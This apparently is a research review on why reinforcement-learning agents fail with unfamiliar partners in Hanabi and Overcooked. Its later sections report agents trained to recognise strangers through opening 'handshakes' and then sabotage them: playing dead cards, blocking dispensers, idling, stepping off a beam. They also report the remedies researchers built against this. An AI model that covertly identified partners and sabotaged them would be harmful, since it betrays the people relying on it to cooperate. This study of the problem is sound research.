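In Hanabi, each agent's designer first trained six self-play solutions, searched for relabellings that preserved their scores, and kept the best 11. The final agent then trained with partners transformed by those 11, which in effect gave it a sample of the conventions a stranger might have learned. Muglich and colleagues compared populations of five agents. Plain self-play agents scored 24.04 with their own partners but averaged only 4.02 with each other. Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations raised the average with each other to 8.61. The learned relabellings raised it to 21.64,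 while the score with their own partners fell only to 23.74. Five agents is a small sample, but the improvement is very large, and it required no change to the rules or scoring.

The method did less well in a layout of OvercookedV2, the revised kitchen game. Cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the agents' scores with their own partners fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mostly because the agents became much worse at the game. The method also fails on the two-lever game, because relabelling the levers cannot turn repeating into switching.

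### Finding the conventions inside a game

A drop in score shows that something went wrong between two agents without showing which signal they read differently. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a more direct measure for Hanabi. Before each play, they calculate the exact probability that the card will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Then

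convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

In one example from Fukushima and colleagues, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. Eight unseen cards fit that description, and three of them could go on a stack, so the play should fail five times in eight. If players make such plays and fail much less often, their partners' choices must have conveyed something beyond the literal hints. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the expected failure rate minus the actual rate is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey only literal content, and the player relies only on what has happened in view. A positive gap can also arise when a partner simply prefers to hint at playable cards, so it doesn't prove that the players are using a convention.

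In an older set of games with 228 human participants, the measure differed between three hand-written agents. Two of the agents chose their hints by reasoning about what the human would do with them. The third, called Outer, gave informative hints without this reasoning. People took about the same literal risk with all three, playing cards that should have failed 38 to 41% of the time. The cards actually failed 34.4% of the time with Outer and 14.4% with the partner people did best with. Two participants supplied more than half of the plays, but the contrast with Outer also held within individual participants. People seem to have played as if Outer's hints meant more than they did, although Outer wasn't working against them.

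*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* uses the same measure to locate particular conventions. It compares people with agents trained by off-belief learning, which trains agents in levels. A level 1 agent learns to interpret a partner's past actions only by their literal content, as if the partner had acted at random. Each higher-level agent interprets past actions as if an agent one level below had taken them, so it can infer more from them. The gap grew from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5, and was 26.16 in 425 human games from a public website.

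One convention accounted for about 75% of the gap at level 5. When the partner gives a colour hint, the agent immediately plays the hinted card, although the hint does not reveal the card's rank. If the hints carried only their literal meaning, these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but they failed 0.8% of the time. People also use this convention, with nearly the same gap.

Human players also use a convention that the agents hardly ever use, in which a hint about one card prompts the partner to play a different card. In 193 human plays of this sort that followed a colour hint, the card played had never received a hint. These plays were expected to fail 69.6% of the time but failed 5.7% of the time. The players on this website publish and teach a system of conventions, so casual players may well use this one less. A person from that community who tried it with a level-5 agent would be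 sending a signal that the agent has had little practice reading.

The study also blocked some of the agents' conventions. When level-5 agents could not play a card straight after a colour hint, their score fell only from 24.10 to 22.07, because they mostly played the cards a turn later. Forbidding them to play any card they knew only from colour hints lowered their score by 5.77 points. Blocking the eight situations that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 1.84 points when all eight were blocked together. The losses from blocking them one at a time added up to only 0.77 points, so the agents can replace one lost signal more easily than several.

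These losses are small next to the 20 or so points that plain self-play agents lose with strangers. The comparison is rough because the agents and training methods differ, but it suggests that being unable to use a convention lowers the score much less than acting on one that the partner doesn't share. An agent that misreads a signal plays the wrong card and loses a life, whereas one that cannot use the signal can still discard a card or wait.

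### Two good players who score almost nothing

When Muglich and colleagues paired plain self-play agents with partners they had not trained with, the median score was 0.12 out of 25. A minority of compatible pairs raised the mean to 4.02. Each agent could score about 24 with its own partner, and training had rewarded only the shared score, so the reward gave the agents no incentive to work against a partner. One might reasonably doubt that mismatched habits alone could lower scores this much.

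Hanabi's scoring helps explain this. Fukushima and colleagues distinguish partial scoring, in which a team keeps its points after losing its third life, from strict scoring, in which its score drops to zero. Under strict scoring, a pair that has correctly placed 15 cards can lose all its points by misreading a third hint. Because each agent signals consistently, a misunderstanding tends to recur, so a pair with clashing conventions can lose three lives quickly even though both agents play just as they do in their best games.

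A misleading hint could leave the partner worse off than no hint, so these agents might fall below the do-nothing baseline. They would still not count as hostile, because each would give its own partner the same hint in the same position.

Good human players can notice the first lost life and adapt. The agents lack this skill, and self-play gave them no occasion to learn it. But adapting is hard even for two players who both want to. Suppose one has pulled lever 3 and the other lever 7, and they get another try. If each copies the other's last choice, they swap levers and miss again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with a dropped phone call, where both people get a busy signal if both call back. The players need some way to settle who switches, and if they have never met, they have no convention for that either.

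Two players who have chosen different actions can use chance to reach a match. If each copies the other with probability one half, exactly one of them will switch half the time, so they will need two more tries on average. Treutlein and colleagues mention a 1999 algorithm by Craig Boutilier that works on this principle, with agents randomising among equally good actions until they happen to coordinate. Agents trained by ordinary self-play don't need such a routine with their usual partners, because they always match.

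An experimenter who suspects that two agents have incompatible conventions can use a method described by Muglich and colleagues, which searches for the relabelling of one agent that gives the highest score with the other. For the agents on levers 3 and 7, swapping those two labels for one agent raises the score from 0 to 1, which shows that they differed only in an arbitrary choice. A failed search doesn't show hostility, because no relabelling reconciles a repeater with a switcher.

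Even if relabelling the stranger's moves improved cooperation, that wouldn't completely rule out hostility. Researchers can deliberately train agents to score badly with outsiders, and such an agent may recognise its own kind by a handshake in the opening moves. Relabelling might turn the stranger's opening moves into that handshake, so the agent would cooperate because it mistook the stranger for a familiar partner. The experimenter would therefore want to check that relabelling still helps when it leaves the opening moves unchanged.

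## Self-play agents with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

In the kitchen game that Carroll and colleagues built, a bad partnership is visible in how the agents move, rather than in wrongly played cards as in Hanabi. An observer can see where an agent was standing and what it was holding when the work stopped. Both cooks can always see the whole kitchen, so neither has to tell the other anything.

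On each timestep, a cook moves one square, stays put, or interacts with whatever is in front of it, such as a pot or a counter. Once a pot holds three onions, the soup takes 20 timesteps to cook, and serving it at a hatch earns both cooks 20 points. Most later studies use the five kitchens from the original one:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the cooks easily bump into each other.
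- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate room. One is close to the onions and the other is close to the serving hatch, so the cooks do best if each takes the jobs that are quick from its side.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop. Traffic flows if both cooks go clockwise or both go anticlockwise.
- Forced Coordination puts the onions and plates on one side and the pots and hatch on the other, so neither cook can serve a soup alone.
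- Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a central counter. A cook can carry onions all the way round, but passing them across the counter is faster.

### A simulated human and sixty real ones

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents in self-play and others in populations of three, whose members practised with one another. To simulate a human partner, they recorded about 16 games per kitchen played by pairs of people and split the recordings in half. They trained a network on each half to predict what a person would do next, a technique called behaviour cloning. They used one network as the training partner for a third kind of agent. No agent trained with the other network, the human proxy, which they used as the unfamiliar partner in tests of 400 timesteps.

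The self-play and population cooks did much worse with the proxy than with partners from their own training. They struggled even to match a behaviour-cloned network in the same role, while the cook trained with a human model did better. Some loss was unavoidable because the proxy is a weaker player than a trained cook. To measure that loss, Carroll and colleagues trained another cook with the proxy itself. That pair scored lower than two self-play cooks together but much higher than a self-play cook with the proxy, so the proxy's lack of skill explains only part of the loss.

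They also tested a cook that used planning instead of learning. It worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took its own first step, looked at what its partner had done, and planned again. In the two kitchens where the computation was feasible, it did very well with a copy of itself and far worse with the proxy. Much of the drop seemed to come from its assumption that the partner would move as efficiently as possible, when people are much slower. The planner worked badly with a stranger even though it pursued only the shared score and had no training in which it could have picked up a tendency to harm strangers.

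The study's two game trees show why it is risky to assume a perfect partner in a kitchen. An opponent's mistake helps the agent, so an agent that plans for a perfect opponent will do at least as well against a weaker one. A partner's mistake hurts it, so a plan that gets the best possible result with a perfect partner may do terribly if the partner does anything else. Carroll and colleagues found some direct evidence of wrong expectations when they used each kind of agent to predict the moves that human participants had made. The agents trained through self-play or in a population predicted them poorly, while the behaviour-cloned networks did reasonably well.

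The participants were 60 people recruited online, and each played all five kitchens with one type of cook. The cook trained with a human model did better than the other two types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The pattern was the same as with the proxy, but weaker. Carroll and colleagues guess that it was weaker because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play cook carrying a soup would go right and then down even when someone was standing in that corner. People could work this out and keep the corner clear, but the proxy never learned to. If they are right, these cooks do better with real people than tests with a simulated human suggest, and would do better still with more practice together than a short test allows.

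The study's clearest cases of deliberate obstruction also came from the human participants. In many games the person made no attempt to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these people, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to see where it would fail. They removed 41 such games, spread fairly evenly over the three types of cook. With those games included, the human-trained cook's advantage over the self-play cook just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Someone who saw only the scores from those games could easily have blamed the agent.

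### Practice with partners of every skill level

Strouse and colleagues wanted to train an agent that could cook with humans, without the expense of recording people. They first trained 32 agents in self-play, each with a different random seed, and kept three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that had reached half of its final reward, and the fully trained agent. This gave them 96 partners with different habits and very different levels of skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent with all of them, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. Because the partners never change, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

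The weaker partners were essential. Strouse and colleagues compared the full method with a version that practised only with fully trained partners. Both were tested in games of 540 timesteps with partners new to both.

| Unfamiliar partner | Soups after practice at all skill levels | Soups after practice with finished cooks only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play cooks of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
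| Untrained cooks | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The most striking result is in the bottom row, where the agent in the last column delivered about one soup per game with an untrained partner, even though it was good at the game and one cook can make soup alone in most of these kitchens. An untrained cook wanders and gets in the way, which accounts for some of this, but the other agent delivered more than eight soups with the same sort of partner. An agent that has only worked with competent partners has had little reason to learn their half of the job, so it may wait when nobody does that half. More partners helped up to a point. With the human proxy, the score rose from 8.4 soups with 4 partners to 10.6 with 32, but was still only 10.8 with 128.

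The method also worked with people. In an online study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games and earned ten cents for every soup. They delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, a population-trained agent, or an agent trained with a model of human play, and they preferred it to all three. Participants also clearly preferred the agent trained with a human model to the population-trained agent, even though teams with either one delivered about equally many soups, so their preferences depended on more than the score.

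Strouse and colleagues used movement as a rough measure of collisions, since a blocked cook cannot move. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved on 35% of timesteps, and it moved more than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. It also split its work between two pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents mostly used one. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant stepped aside.

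Movement is only an indirect sign of cooperation, and an exact count of collisions would have a similar weakness. Every collision involves two cooks, and when they meet head-on in a corridor, each blocks the other. A count would measure how well the pair coordinated, but not which cook was at fault or whether either collided on purpose.

### Cooks that block and cooks that stand still

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023), 25 people played 40-second rounds with four cooks in two of the kitchens and commented on each. One cook was trained by plain self-play. The other three each learned from a set of eight policies, made diverse in different ways. For the first of these, the policies were trained to choose different actions from each other. For the second, they were trained to score badly when paired with each other. The third, CoMeDi, learned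 from policies trained the same way as the second's, but with a safeguard against deliberate sabotage. The table gives each cook's average number of soups per round when paired with a copy of itself and with people.

| Cook | Ring, with copy | Ring, with people | Cramped Room, with copy | Cramped Room, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.47 | 2.08 | 4.36 | 3.68 |
| Different actions | 1.90 | 2.24 | 2.75 | 3.36 |
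| Low joint scores | 3.06 | 2.48 | 4.68 | 4.28 |
| CoMeDi | 5.36 | 3.68 | 5.52 | 4.72 |

CoMeDi did best with human partners in both kitchens. In Coordination Ring it also did better than an expert human, who averaged 3.25 soups with a separate group of eight participants.

People complained most about the first two cooks. They wrote that these cooks would "block" them, and that one "just stood around the onions and did nothing". In Cramped Room, one participant had a plate ready but couldn't reach the finished soup because the cook trained on different actions was standing in front of the pot with an onion. The participant thought it was trying to add the onion to the full pot. Another participant reported that the self-play cook would pick up a plate while a pot still needed onions and then not know what to do.

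If these agents were holding back because their partner was an outsider, they should have done better with copies of themselves. The self-play agent did. But the agent that drew some of the worst complaints about blocking delivered more soups with people than with its own copy in both kitchens, assuming the simulated rounds were as long as the human ones. It probably just played poorly and got in the way of every partner, including its own copy. The participants couldn't have known this, because they never saw it play with anyone else.

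Sarkar and colleagues also explain one way a cook ends up standing idle. Some of their agents in Cramped Room pick up an onion and wait for the human to fetch a plate. If the human doesn't, the agent could put the onion down and fetch the plate itself, but that never happens in self-play under any of the conventions it learned from, so it keeps waiting. One participant saw a similar wait by the self-play cook as a sign of trust, writing that it "trusted me more than the others".

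It is less clear that people and the self-play cook had clashing conventions. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of CoMeDi's eight conventions best matched the play in its games with people. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 participants were closest to the first convention, the one plain self-play had found. Yet the self-play cook had the lowest score with people in that kitchen. No participant followed any convention perfectly, so small departures from a shared convention may have been enough to make it play badly. The evidence is only suggestive, since more than half of the moments examined fitted no convention clearly, and the participants were playing with CoMeDi, which may have influenced how they played.

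### The same reward with more varied practice

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had also considered that practice with a human model might help only because a clumsy partner leads the agent into more varied situations, and not because the partner resembles a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, because population training and the planner should also have coped with varied situations, and both had failed. But they didn't rule it out, and suggested training one agent on many kitchens to see whether self-play would then work better.

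Gessler and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They first showed in a toy game that agents can fail with strangers even when there is no convention to disagree about. One agent, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. This lights a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even tells the other agent, Bob, which animal she saw, so he can always guess correctly whichever button she chooses. Ten pairs trained in self-play still failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all ten Alices.

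They then applied the same idea to Overcooked. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and another ten, with the same reward, in self-play that began each game from an unusual position. To find these positions, they periodically had the separately trained agents play together and saved every tenth state of those games. No agent trained with one from another run, so agents from different runs had no chance to develop shared conventions.

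| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: stranger | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, agents lost hardly any score with strangers, as few strategies earn a high score there. In Forced Coordination, varied starts removed nearly all of the loss. They also raised the score of paired strangers from 36% to 76% of the score with familiar partners in Counter Circuit, and from 45% to 74% in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from unfamiliar situations. That seems right for Forced Coordination, but cooks in Coordination Ring still lose 71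 points with a stranger. The ring is also the kitchen with two equally good directions of travel, so some of the remaining loss could well come from clashing conventions.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* reports an experiment close to the one Carroll and colleagues had wanted. A program generates up to about 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens, and a single agent practises in self-play across them for three billion timesteps. A simpler game shows how this might help with strangers. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points by standing on different green squares. Ordinary self-play pairs learn a fixed rule, such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and coordinate badly with a partner from a pair that learned the reverse. When the starting positions and green squares change between games, a fixed rule no longer works, and the agent has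 to look at where its partner is going. Agents trained this way earned a normalised score of 0.931 with strangers on an arrangement they had never seen, where a player that always responded perfectly would get 0.955. In the kitchen game, agents trained with this method scored higher with human partners than agents from population-based training did, and participants rated them as better partners than agents from every other method.

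Training in varied kitchens does not completely remove conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tests agents trained this way in a foraging game, where both players must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. They coped well with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. In Coordination Ring, when holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some separately trained agents of this kind still preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Varied partners alone are not enough either. In the foraging game, Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had practised with varied partners, failed when the goals were in new places.

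This newer work addresses the problem by combining the two. It first trains several self-play agents across many kitchens, keeps early, middle and late versions of each, and then trains a new agent with all of them across many kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next timestep, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. Each of 73 participants played a 200-timestep game with this agent and with each of five others, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored highest, although it had never trained in either kitchen and most of its competitors had. Participants also rated it as less frustrating than the others and as getting in their way less.

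This agent behaves differently with different partners. In one situation in the ring, one pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to bring another. With a poorly trained partner, it is more likely to finish the first pot itself, which secures at least one soup. In Cramped Room, it tends to move away from a partner that plays like a beginner. Staying out of a clumsy partner's way is a sensible way to earn the reward they share, though an observer might mistake it for shunning. Treating partners differently is therefore weak evidence of hostility until someone has checked whether it helps the pair.

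### When only one cook knows the recipe

Much of the difficulty in the old kitchens came from unfamiliar situations, so Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to make coordination itself harder. Each cook sees only the area around it, there are several ingredients, and the recipe changes. In some kitchens only one cook can see which soup to make and has to let the other know. It might put an ingredient on a counter or, where a button is available, press it to show both cooks the recipe for a small penalty.

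Self-play cooks usually invent a private signal, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Strangers don't understand the signal or misread it, and the cooks either stop working or keep delivering the wrong soup. In one kitchen without a button, pairs averaged 145 points with familiar partners and −81 with strangers. Varied starting positions raised the score with strangers only to −55. Other-Play, designed to prevent arbitrary signals, raised it to −3. Fictitious Co-Play raised it to 6, but its agents earned only 35 with familiar partners.

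A pair averaging −81 does worse than two idle cooks, who would score 0. The do-nothing baseline is slightly different, because it would freeze only one cook and let the other carry on, perhaps serving wrong soups by itself. But the comparison is close enough to show that a cook can harm a stranger with a signal that was useful to its own partner. That harm would satisfy the first condition for hostility, but the second isn't met, because the cook sends the same signal regardless of who its partner is.

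### What the kitchen experiments leave open

These studies describe a few kinds of failure. Cooks walk their usual route into someone coming the other way, wait for a partner to do its usual job, hold an item they cannot use, freeze, or serve the wrong soup. A cook trying to sabotage a stranger could also follow the stranger around to block each new route, or keep taking plates it had no use for. None of the studies describes such behaviour in its self-play cooks, but none tested for it, and their descriptions are mostly informal.

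We also can't be sure that every cook's reward was perfectly shared. Strouse and colleagues gave players an extra point for each tomato they put in a pot, to help them learn. If only the cook who added the tomato got the point, it had a slight reason to do that job itself rather than leave it to its partner. The incentive is small compared with the 20 points for a soup, and it doesn't reward making the partner fail. But it could make a cook a little more likely to take over the work than the shared reward alone would.

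More varied practice improved the cooks' play with strangers without any change to the reward for serving soup, which is good evidence that these failures do not require hostility. It is weaker evidence about why any particular cook failed, because the retrained cook is a different agent. The improvement alone also doesn't show whether a cook had been lost in unfamiliar situations or had been using them to recognise outsiders, since similar training is used to address both problems. Gessler and colleagues use self-play that starts from positions reached with a stranger, and Sarkar and colleagues use almost the same treatment as a safeguard against cooks that learn to sabotage strangers. The main reason to think Gessler's cooks were lost is that their training had never rewarded them for making a stranger fail.

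## Agents trained to sabotage unfamiliar partners

Researchers have also trained agents that are rewarded when a stranger fails, mostly without intending to create saboteurs. They needed a varied set of practice partners, so they rewarded each new agent for working badly with the existing ones. Some of the new agents learned to recognise unfamiliar partners and sabotage the game. This is the clearest case so far of agents learning to harm strangers in a cooperative game.

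### Rewarding an agent for incompatibility

A set of practice partners is of little use if its members differ only superficially. For example, two cooks might walk to the same pot by different routes, yet swapping them would not reduce the number of soups made. Sarkar and colleagues point out that a method that rewards agents for choosing different actions would still treat these cooks as quite distinct. They instead measure how far the score drops when partners are swapped. *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, by Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, also uses compatibility to find agents that differ in more than superficial ways. The general approach, cross-play minimisation, trains an agent to score well with copies of itself and badly with other agents.

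Sarkar and colleagues train their agents one at a time. The first learns by ordinary self-play. Each later agent π maximises

J(π, π) − α J(π, π*),

where π* is whichever earlier agent π currently does best with, and α is a positive weight. The minus sign inverts the reward when the partner is a stranger. If α is 0.5, a soup that earns the agent 20 points with its own copy costs it 10 points with the earlier agent. The kitchen's rules still give both cooks the same score, but the training objective now pays the new agent for keeping that score down.

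Cross-play minimisation works as intended in a small game called Blind Bandits. Two players each make a series of left or right choices without seeing the other's choices. Many combinations earn one prize, while a second prize requires one exact sequence. Ordinary self-play nearly always finds the easy prize, and training for different actions usually just finds another way to earn it. With cross-play minimisation and α set to 1, a second agent that went for the easy prize would total zero, because the penalty for scoring with the first agent would cancel the reward it earned with its own partner. The second agent consistently learned the exact sequence instead.

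### A plate in an odd place

Players in Blind Bandits cannot find out who their partner is. When players can see each other, however, a new agent can lower its score with strangers without learning a new way to play.

Sarkar and colleagues illustrate this sabotage with two cooks. At the start of the game, the blue cook puts a plate down in a strange place. A green cook from the same training run has learned to pick it up, but any other green cook ignores it and goes on fetching onions. If the blue cook then sees that the plate is gone, it cooks normally. If the plate is still there, the partner must be a stranger, and every soup would count against the blue cook, so it sabotages the game, for example by doing nothing until time runs out.

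Some agents learn a handshake, a set of opening moves that identifies their training partners, and sabotage the game when a partner doesn't perform it. In a cooking game, two agents with different handshakes can score close to zero together even if they cook in exactly the same way afterward. A training objective that rewards a new agent for scoring poorly with earlier ones will then treat it as having a new strategy, although only its handshake is different.

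The handshake lowers the self-play score only slightly. A pair that would serve 12 soups in 400 timesteps, for 240 points, loses about 3 points if it spends five timesteps on the plate. If sabotage prevents ten soups with a stranger, the agent gains 100 points when α is 0.5. Sabotage does not lower the self-play score, because two copies of the agent always complete the handshake and never face an abandoned plate.

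### Stepping off the beam

It can be hard to prove that a bad move in Overcooked is sabotage, so Sarkar and colleagues designed a game in which one move is never sensible. In Balance Beam, two players start at random places on a line of five positions. On each of two turns, both must move one or two positions left or right at the same time. They earn a point for landing on the same position and otherwise lose a fifth of a point for every position between them. If either steps off the line, the game ends and the pair loses a point for each remaining turn, including the current one. The best total is 2 and the worst is −2.

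Two players who stay on the line can never be more than four positions apart, so they lose at most 0.8 points a turn. Stepping off loses at least one point, and a player always has a move that stays on, so no convention could make stepping off the right choice.

Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent by self-play and a second by cross-play minimisation. When the two played together, a player stepped off the line in 16% of games, and the average score was −0.392. The second agent averaged only 1.616 with its own copy, so its handshake was a much greater handicap than misplacing a plate, because identifying the partner took one of the game's two turns.

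The second agent's performance with strangers depended on how they played. Sarkar and colleagues also wrote two simple partners by hand, one that broke ties by moving left and one that broke them by moving right. The first agent turned out to play much like the right-moving one. The second agent had trained with neither partner, and it scored −0.656 with the right-moving one and 1.128 with the left-moving one. It apparently learned to fail with partners that resembled the first agent, which it had been rewarded for failing with, and to work reasonably well with at least one other kind.

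### Hiding who the partner is

Sarkar and colleagues propose a remedy called mixed-play, which keeps the inverted reward but makes the evidence about the partner unreliable. Each mixed-play game has two phases, with the switch at a random moment. In the first phase, either the new agent or the earlier one is picked at random to choose each action of both players, and training ignores the score. In the second, the new agent controls both players and earns the normal, positive reward.

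The blue cook may now find an untouched plate on the counter while its partner is in fact its own copy. Sabotage would then cost it points. Mixed-play enters the objective with a weight β, which becomes

J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β J_M(π, π*),

where J_M is the expected score in the second part of these games. As a simplification, suppose that cross-play brings the agent to an untouched plate x times and mixed-play brings it there m times, and that cooperating from there is worth V points in either case. Cooperating then adds (βm − αx)V to the objective, so it pays as long as βm is larger than αx.

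| Weight β | Score with own copy | Score with first agent | Games with a step off the line | Games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

The last two columns refer to games with the first agent. At a weight of 0.5, no agent stepped off the line, and the new agent played perfectly with its own copy. Its score with the first agent was low, as expected for two agents with different conventions. At a weight of 1, the pair got a perfect score in 24% of games because the new agent had begun to copy the first. At 0.25, the new agent stayed on the line but made some poor moves with its own copy to do badly with the first agent, so an agent that avoids blatant sabotage may still not be playing in good faith.

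Mixed-play also depends on handshakes reducing an agent's reward, because the agent could test its partner again after the random moment. If signaling carries no penalty, as in some games with a message channel, the agent can repeat the handshake at every timestep and identify its partner despite mixed-play. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing such channels or penalizing their use.

### Throwing the game in Hanabi

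*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in the card game. In the simplest method, an agent played three-quarters of its training games with its own copy and a quarter with a fixed partner, with the reward inverted in the games with the fixed partner. The researchers repeated this with four different fixed partners. The resulting agents scored about 23.9 out of 25 with their own copies and almost exactly zero with the partners they were trained to oppose.

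To find out why, Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. Each such play loses the team a life, and a team that loses all three scores zero under the strict scoring they used. The agents made between 1.14 and 2.36 such plays per game, depending on the partner. The figure was lowest with a partner that preferred colour hints, which rarely prove that a card is unplayable. With that partner, the agent mostly played cards it knew nothing about, a bad move that this count excludes.

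These plays are hard to explain as a misunderstanding. A player can always discard or give a hint instead of playing a dead card, because the rules forbid discarding only when the team has all its hint tokens and hinting only when it has none. The agents can't have played dead cards often with their own copies, or they would not have scored 23.9.

They also did it 1.57 times per game with partners they had never trained against. Cui and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to notice when a partner was not a copy of themselves and then play badly. In Balance Beam, the saboteur cooperated with one of the two unfamiliar partners, but in Hanabi the agents sabotaged strangers in general. One agent trained to oppose a partner called Rank Bot scored about 1 point or less with each of three other partners.

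Their own method, ADVERSITY, redraws the agent's partner at each step, so the agent has no stable partner to identify. It then reinterprets the game so far as if the newly drawn partner had been playing all along. This is possible in Hanabi because players cannot see their own cards. The same hints and plays usually fit several possible deals, so the method can pick a deal in which the drawn partner could have played that way. Players in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, so Sarkar and colleagues needed a different remedy.

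Agents trained with ADVERSITY played known dead cards at most 0.10 times per game. Ordinary agents trained by off-belief learning do so 0.057 times per game with their own copies, through mistakes and risky bets. The ADVERSITY agent that opposed Rank Bot scored about 2 points with it, but about 20 with two of the other three partners. An unusual convention would likely produce this pattern, since it would suit some partners and not others.

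### Sabotage that survives the remedy

In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) measured sabotage in a game where two particles try to meet at one of four landmarks. They added a boundary that ends the game if either particle crosses it. They trained eight agents with each of three methods and counted how often a new agent's games with its predecessors ended early.

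| Method | Average | Seventh agent | Eighth agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-play minimisation alone | 59% | 98% | 65% |
| With mixed-play | 9% | 17.5% | 57% |
| With simulated self-play | 1.1% | 9% | 0% |

The third method simulates self-play from any position reached with a stranger, whereas mixed-play uses one such position per game. With mixed-play, the first six agents never left the arena. The game has only four landmarks, so later agents may have run out of genuinely different ways to play, and leaving would then be the easiest way to fail with all their predecessors. The 59% is harder to interpret because agents trained by cross-play minimisation alone averaged about 2 points with their own copies, compared with 31 for mixed-play, so some of their exits could have been due to incompetence.

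Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, got worse results from mixed-play. In the Cramped Room kitchen, agents trained with it scored 220 with their own copies and 2 with each other, and they blocked the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. Agents trained with the paper's proposed method scored 240 in both pairings, so agents can score well in that kitchen and still work with each other. In a coin-collecting game, Lauffer and colleagues marked one square that took 0.1 points from both players for every timestep either stood on it. Agents trained with mixed-play soon learned to stand there when paired with strangers.

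This happens partly because an agent can sabotage strangers without recognising them as strangers. Lauffer and colleagues show this with a game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number where the row and column meet.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

One team could settle on A with C and another on B with E. Each team would score 1, and a pair mixed from the two would score 0. If the first team's column player switches from C to D, that team loses 0.1 points and a stranger who plays B gets −1 instead of 0. Cross-play minimisation rewards this switch unless α is very small. D is worse than C whatever the other player does, so its only use is to lower the score with strangers. Mixed-play can't prevent the switch, because the player chooses D without any information about its partner.

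Lauffer and colleagues therefore require every agent to be the best possible partner for someone, which rules out D. Their method trains each agent only to raise its own score with a special partner, called a manipulator, which the researchers later discard. The manipulator chooses its behaviour so that the agents it trains will score badly with each other, but the agents are never rewarded for a stranger's loss. The researchers have no proof that the method always produces agents that meet the requirement. In the coin game, however, its agents began by collecting different colours, then switched to collecting the same one when they turned out to be mismatched.

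### Whether these agents are hostile

The Hanabi agents fit the definition of hostility well. Players must act on every turn, so the closest they can come to doing nothing is a harmless discard or hint. Playing a dead card leaves the partner worse off than that, and the agents do this with strangers but rarely with their own copies. They gain nothing else from it, since both players receive the same game score. They also continue to do it in test games after training, when they are no longer rewarded for low scores.

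Other cases are less clearly hostility to outsiders. The blue cook that does nothing after a failed handshake is refusing to help, which isn't hostile unless it also gets in the way. A cook that blocks the plate dispenser does leave the stranger worse off than a partner that did nothing, because one cook can make soup alone in Cramped Room. The player who picks D commits sabotage, but it doesn't single out outsiders, since it would pick D with anyone, including its own partner.

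Under a definition based on behaviour, these agents are hostile whatever their designers intended. The training objective rewarded low scores with other agents, the agents learned to produce them, and the stranger loses lives as a result. One could object to the word "hostile" because the researchers did not want the sabotage. Sarkar and colleagues wanted varied partners, and both they and Cui and colleagues treated the sabotage as a defect to remove. Lauffer and colleagues call it self-sabotage, since the agent also lowers its own score in the game it is supposed to be playing.

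The word suggests something broader than the evidence supports. These agents learned to ruin one game, and nothing indicates that they would harm strangers in another. Further training on the ordinary shared score would presumably remove the habit fairly quickly, because every sabotaged game would then lower their score.

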